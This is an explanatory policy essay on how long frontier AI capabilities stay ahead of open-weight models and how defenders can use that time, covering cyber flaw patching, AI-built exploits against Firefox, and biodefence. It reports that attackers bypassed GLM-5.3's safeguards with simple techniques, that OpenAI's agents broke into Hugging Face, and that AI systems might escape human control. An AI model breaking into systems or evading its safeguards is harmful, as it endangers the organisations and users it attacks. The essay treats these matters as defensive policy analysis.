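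McGuire thinks the United States should extend its lead before it regulates. He argues that as long as China is close behind, no president will accept rules that might let it catch up, and Chinese developers will cut corners because they believe they can win. In his view, a longer lead would allow time for careful rules. But the main tool for extending the lead is control over chips, and a follower seems to need fewer of them than most people had assumed, judging by Kaplan's figures.

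Those figures also make an agreement on the pace of training harder to verify. Several proposals would have inspectors monitor every large cluster of chips. backslashN describes one, Plan A, in which developers would share new training methods openly, on the theory that nobody could use them without a monitored cluster. If a dangerous model takes less computing power than Plan A assumes, it could be trained on a smaller cluster that is easier to hide. Another commenter concludes that a pause under such a plan could not last as long.

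An agreement about publication would be much easier to check than one about training. Everyone can see when a company posts a model on Hugging Face, whereas a government cannot easily see what its rival is training. China and the United States could each require tests before their companies publish the weights of models above a certain capability, and neither would have to let the other's inspectors into its data centres. Amodei thinks limited cooperation to keep AI from helping anyone make biological weapons may be possible, because it is in China's interest too. An agreement about publication would not slow training in either country, but it would cover the release of weights, which nobody can undo.

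## What could be done with the months before open-weight models catch up?

Software makers and other defenders can use these months to prepare for attacks. A dangerous capability usually appears first at one or two leading developers, and other people can't run it on their own machines until an open-weight model matches it. In 2026, defenders used the time to find more than 130,000 software flaws, but open-source projects fixed only about one in eight of the flaws that Anthropic reported to them. This time would help less against biological weapons, because some of the defences take years.

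### Why capabilities start with a few developers and then spread

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, attribute this pattern to the falling cost of training. When training methods improve, a given level of performance takes less computing power, so more developers can afford to reach it (the "access effect"). Better methods also let every developer, including the richest, get more out of the computing power it already has (the "performance effect").

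Suppose that a capability takes 100 units of computing power to train today, and that better methods cut this by two thirds every year. A developer with 100 units can train it now. A developer with 10 units has to wait until the requirement has fallen tenfold, which takes ln 10 / ln 3 = 2.1 years, and one with a single unit has to wait 4.2 years. By the time the developer with 10 units has the capability, the developer with 100 can train a model that would take 1,000 units with today's methods.

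In practice, followers don't wait as long, partly because they can train on the leaders' outputs, which is called distillation. Anson Ho estimated that distillation shrinks a tenfold gap in computing power to between twofold and just over threefold. At the same rate of improvement, the wait would be 8 to 13 months.

The developer that spends the most is likely to discover a dangerous capability while hardly anyone else can use it, but it can't keep the capability to itself permanently. Restraint by the leading developers may still be useful if it gives other people more time before the capability spreads.

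### The adaptation buffer

The policy researcher Helen Toner calls this period an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She was responding to a proposal to keep dangerous AI from terrorists indefinitely by tracking chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards into models.

Toner thinks such a strategy confuses two kinds of target. A government can follow progress at the frontier by watching the few largest training runs, which keep getting more expensive. But to stop novices from hacking a power grid, it has to restrict a fixed level of capability, which gets cheaper to reach every year. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium. Inspectors could watch the big enrichment plants at first, but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

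An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that controlling nuclear weapons has taken decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and was feasible only because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) likewise argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that restricting the spread of AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks good uses along with bad ones. They want society to put more effort into adapting to AI.

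In Toner's account, the buffer begins when experts can clearly foresee a capability and ends when it is widely available. It can therefore be longer than the lag between closed and open-weight models. Preparation succeeds if

time needed to prepare ≤ advance notice + lag.

There are two ways to gain more time to prepare for a capability before it becomes widely available. Developers can delay wide access to it, and Toner supports the current practice of keeping the newest models private for some months. Researchers can also forecast capabilities earlier, for example with trials that measure how much a model helps people with the steps of making a biological weapon.

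Toner doesn't claim this will always be enough. Several threats could arrive at once, or a new technique could suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking. The second possibility looks realistic, given how much Z.ai improved GLM-5.2's hacking skills with post-training alone. She also limits the argument to misuse by people. Adaptation offers little protection against AI systems that escape human control, because society has no experience of adapting to them.

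### What defenders did with Claude Mythos

Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview is the best test of the idea so far. About 50 organisations had access in April 2026, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in June.

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by 22 May, and several said they were finding bugs over ten times as fast as before. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6.

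The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that the partners' total had reached at least 129,000 verified flaws by the end of July. Anthropic's own scans of open-source software had added 5,500 by October. Reviewers had rated more than 33,000 of the combined total as high or critical. Anthropic thinks the real impact is at least five times higher, because it surveyed only some of its partners.

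These are Anthropic's own figures, but there is some outside evidence of a surge. Epoch AI (2026) counted about 1,550 serious flaws that notable organisations published in June, more than three times the monthly record before Mythos Preview.

### Fixing takes longer than finding

Nobody has published how many of the 129,000 flaws the partners have fixed, but Anthropic keeps a public count for open-source software. The table compares the figures from May with those Anthropic (2026) gave in November. Coopersmith (2026) copied the May figures to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

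| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that rate, the maintainers would need almost four more years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic stopped reporting new flaws.

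The backlog is probably smaller than it looks. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, so some will be false alarms, and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without telling anyone. But VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in the detailed ledger accompanying the count, and more than 1,600 marked as duplicates. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe security flaws and that six others were minor. VulnCheck sells information about software flaws, so it has an interest in the subject, but anyone can check the ledger.

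The delay comes mostly from a shortage of people. Six outside security firms check what the models find, and by November they had reviewed 6,376 of 37,966 candidate flaws. Maintainers are often volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. Companies that fix their own code are faster. In three weeks, users of Anthropic's Claude Security tool patched more than 2,100 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7, a model already on general sale. In June, Anthropic said it would gradually move its support from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the fixes installed.

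### Was the lag long enough?

A serious open-source flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models lag the leading models by 6 to 7 months in cyber capabilities. That is easily enough time to fix any one flaw, but not enough to fix thousands with the people available.

It also isn't obvious when the head start ended. It lasted four to seven months, depending on which skill matters. In August, Epoch AI wrote that no open-weight model had the cyber skills that Anthropic and OpenAI were keeping for approved customers. In late September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that comparable models "have now arrived". They meant Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which came out about four months after Mythos Preview and can also build complete attacks by itself. In their simulated tests, attackers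 used simple techniques to get around its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which did as well as Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks, came out almost seven months after Mythos Preview.

It is hard to say whether this prevented any attacks. VulnCheck has tracked 442 officially catalogued flaws that Anthropic's work uncovered and found that attackers had used only two of them. It concludes that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But the number would also be low if defenders had fixed the flaws before attackers could use them, and these figures don't show which explanation is right.

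### Attacks on flaws that already have a fix

A patch protects only the people who install it. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) notes that most cyberattacks use known flaws that companies haven't patched yet. Companies often have to test a patch first to make sure it doesn't crash their systems, and many patches require them to shut something down for a while.

A fix can also help attackers. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* that a published patch shows where the flaw was, so anyone who compares the old and new code can work out how to attack people who haven't updated. They call the time before those people update the "patch gap". Working out an attack used to take an expert a lot of time, but in June 2026 these Anthropic researchers showed that Mythos Preview could do it in hours.

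By October an open-weight model could do something similar. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes experiments by Epoch AI with GLM-5.3 and Firefox. Mozilla publishes its code, including security fixes that it hasn't yet sent to users. GLM-5.3 used these fixes to build working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. A user only had to visit a web page for the attacker to read a file on the user's computer.

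Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing power, but the Firefox research as a whole cost more than $100,000. The researchers gave the model up to 48 hours, and its fastest attempt took 12. No provider blocked the work. The attacks on the newest versions also relied on a separate flaw, which Epoch AI reported to Mozilla and which Mozilla fixed on 27 October.

Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing. Ament and colleagues don't find this very reassuring, because better prompts or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. They make no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers or defenders more overall.

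Shortening the time between publishing a fix and delivering it helps against this kind of attack. Finding more flaws is not enough, because each fix that developers publish early gives attackers something to work from. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week. If developers published fixes at random times during the week and every fix went out in the next update, about 70% of fixes would be public for more than two days before users got them, and 93% for more than 12 hours. With daily updates, no fix would be public for more than a day, although half would still be public for more than 12 hours. Ament and colleagues also suggest keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, which would close this part of the gap completely for software whose maintainers can do this.

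A lag of several months is enough time to change a release schedule, but it is less likely to be enough for a hospital or factory to replace hard-to-update machines.

### Why biology needs longer

Amodei expects biological weapons to be harder to defend against than cyberattacks. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he writes that attackers have a strong advantage in biology and that a catastrophe could be much worse. In his July statement, which Anthropic published, he cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for developing and distributing covid-19 vaccines, as evidence that defence takes years.

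Software is unusual because a company can write a fix once, test it in days and send it to everyone at almost no cost. A vaccine must go through trials in people, and then somebody has to manufacture it and deliver it to clinics. A biological virus also spreads by itself, so an attacker needs only one release, while defenders may have to protect billions of people.

The table compares several defences with a lag of 6 to 7 months. The figure for new drugs is the time Amodei gives for a typical candidate to pass through American or European approval.

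| Defence | Time it takes | Does the lag cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Patching one serious open-source flaw | About 2 weeks | Yes |
| First covid-19 vaccine, from the virus's genome to American authorisation | About 11 months | No |
| Clearing Anthropic's open-source backlog at the 2026 pace | Almost 4 years | No |
| Approval of a typical new drug | 7 to 8 years | No |

The covid-19 vaccines were developed exceptionally fast, but most of the world still waited much longer than 11 months for doses. Amodei wants regulators to accept more evidence from AI simulations. That may help with biodefence, but trials and factories would still take time.

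For biological defence, Toner, who stresses that she isn't a biosecurity expert, suggests that companies selling made-to-order DNA should screen their orders and that governments should stockpile protective equipment and monitor for outbreaks. None of these measures requires a new treatment, so governments could start on them now.

In biology, advance notice matters more than the lag. Toner thinks the buffer for known pathogens has already begun, because OpenAI wrote that its Deep Research system was "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" create known biological threats. If she is right, governments got a warning well before any open-weight model with that ability. A few extra months at the end of the buffer would make little difference to a vaccine programme, so the case is stronger for testing models before release and not publishing those that fail.

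### Limiting access and slowing training have different effects

Restraint can give defenders more time with a new capability if developers limit access to it, but less time if they slow training.

The simple model used earlier to estimate delays shows the difference. Suppose a dangerous capability appears 8 points above today's frontier on Epoch AI's index, which is four months of progress at the leaders' usual pace in that model. The table shows how many months from now each group would reach it. "Warning" is how long after the leaders an open-weight model reaches it.

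| Leaders' policy | Leaders reach it | Independent followers reach it | Warning | Half-dependent followers reach it | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 4 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Train at the same pace, release nothing new | 4 | 8 | 4 | 13.5 | 9.5 |
| Halve the pace of training | 8 | 8 | 0 | 10.2 | 2.2 |
| Stop training | Never | 8 | None | 13.5 | None |

If the leaders keep training but keep their new models private, followers who partly depend on them fall further behind, and defenders with early access have more than nine months instead of four. In practice the gain would be smaller, because followers would learn something from the announcement alone, as they did with Mythos Preview. Restricting access also works only while every company with the capability does it, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 within weeks of Anthropic's announcement.

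If the leaders halve their pace and followers progress independently, the warning disappears, and defenders get no chance to use the capability first. Even if followers are half-dependent on the leaders, the warning drops to about two months. If the leaders stop altogether, an open-weight developer may build the capability first and could publish it before anyone has used it for defence.

In the table, slowing down delays the capability itself by 2.2 months when followers are half-dependent. That delay helps with preparations that don't need the new model, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login, keeping good backups or stockpiling masks. It helps less with finding flaws, because defenders need the new model for that.

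Slower training can also reduce the risk that a company loses control of models it is still improving in private, which limits on access don't address. Limiting access is the better fit for someone who fears criminals more than the frontier models themselves. Companies that want to do both could slow training and give defenders a longer period of early access to each new model, so that defenders don't lose time to prepare as followers catch up.

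Developers that trail the leaders can also give defenders more time by delaying the release of their weights. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3 because of the cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Such a delay doesn't reduce the leaders' lead, but it helps only if someone uses the time to fix security problems.

### What delaying open models costs

Defenders also use open-weight models, sometimes because the safeguards on closed ones block their work. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's security team first tried to analyse the attack with closed frontier models. This meant submitting large numbers of real attack commands, which the providers' safeguards blocked. Willison quotes the team's complaint that these safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The team switched to GLM-5.2 on its own computers,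 and that worked. OpenAI confirmed that Hugging Face had begun its investigation with open-source models before OpenAI's staff got in touch.

GLM-5.2 had been out for only a month when the attack happened. If it had been released two months later, the team would have had to make do with an older model.

Programmes for approved defenders are meant to solve this problem. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the company's generally available models block most cyber work, and describes three levels of access with fewer restrictions for security professionals. The Hacker News describes a test of 50 cyber tasks in which Claude Opus 5.5 blocked all of them for ordinary users and 46 for users at the lowest level. At the middle level it blocked none and completed 34, as many as it did without safeguards. Some of the blocking at the lowest level is deliberate,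 since that level doesn't cover practice attacks. But defenders have to apply in advance and get the right level, and a small organisation may not think to apply until it is under attack.

Smaller countries have a further reason to want open models. The think tank ORF Middle East argues that open models may be the only realistic basis for cyber defence in the near term for most states and companies. The company or the US government can cut off a government that relies on a closed American model, but neither can take away weights it has already downloaded. Researchers who study how models work internally also need the weights, and they lose time when a release is late.

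These drawbacks are a good reason to keep any delay short and limit it to models with dangerous capabilities, but they don't show that immediate release is better. Attackers can use the same weights that helped Hugging Face, and GLM-5.3 produced its Firefox attacks without a single refusal. How much harm a delay does depends largely on who gets access while it lasts. Project Glasswing had invited about 200 organisations by June, when Anthropic itself spoke of millions of vulnerable organisations and developers. Those outside the programme still benefit when Microsoft or Mozilla fixes a product they use, as long as they install the update, but no Glasswing partner is checking the software they have written for themselves.
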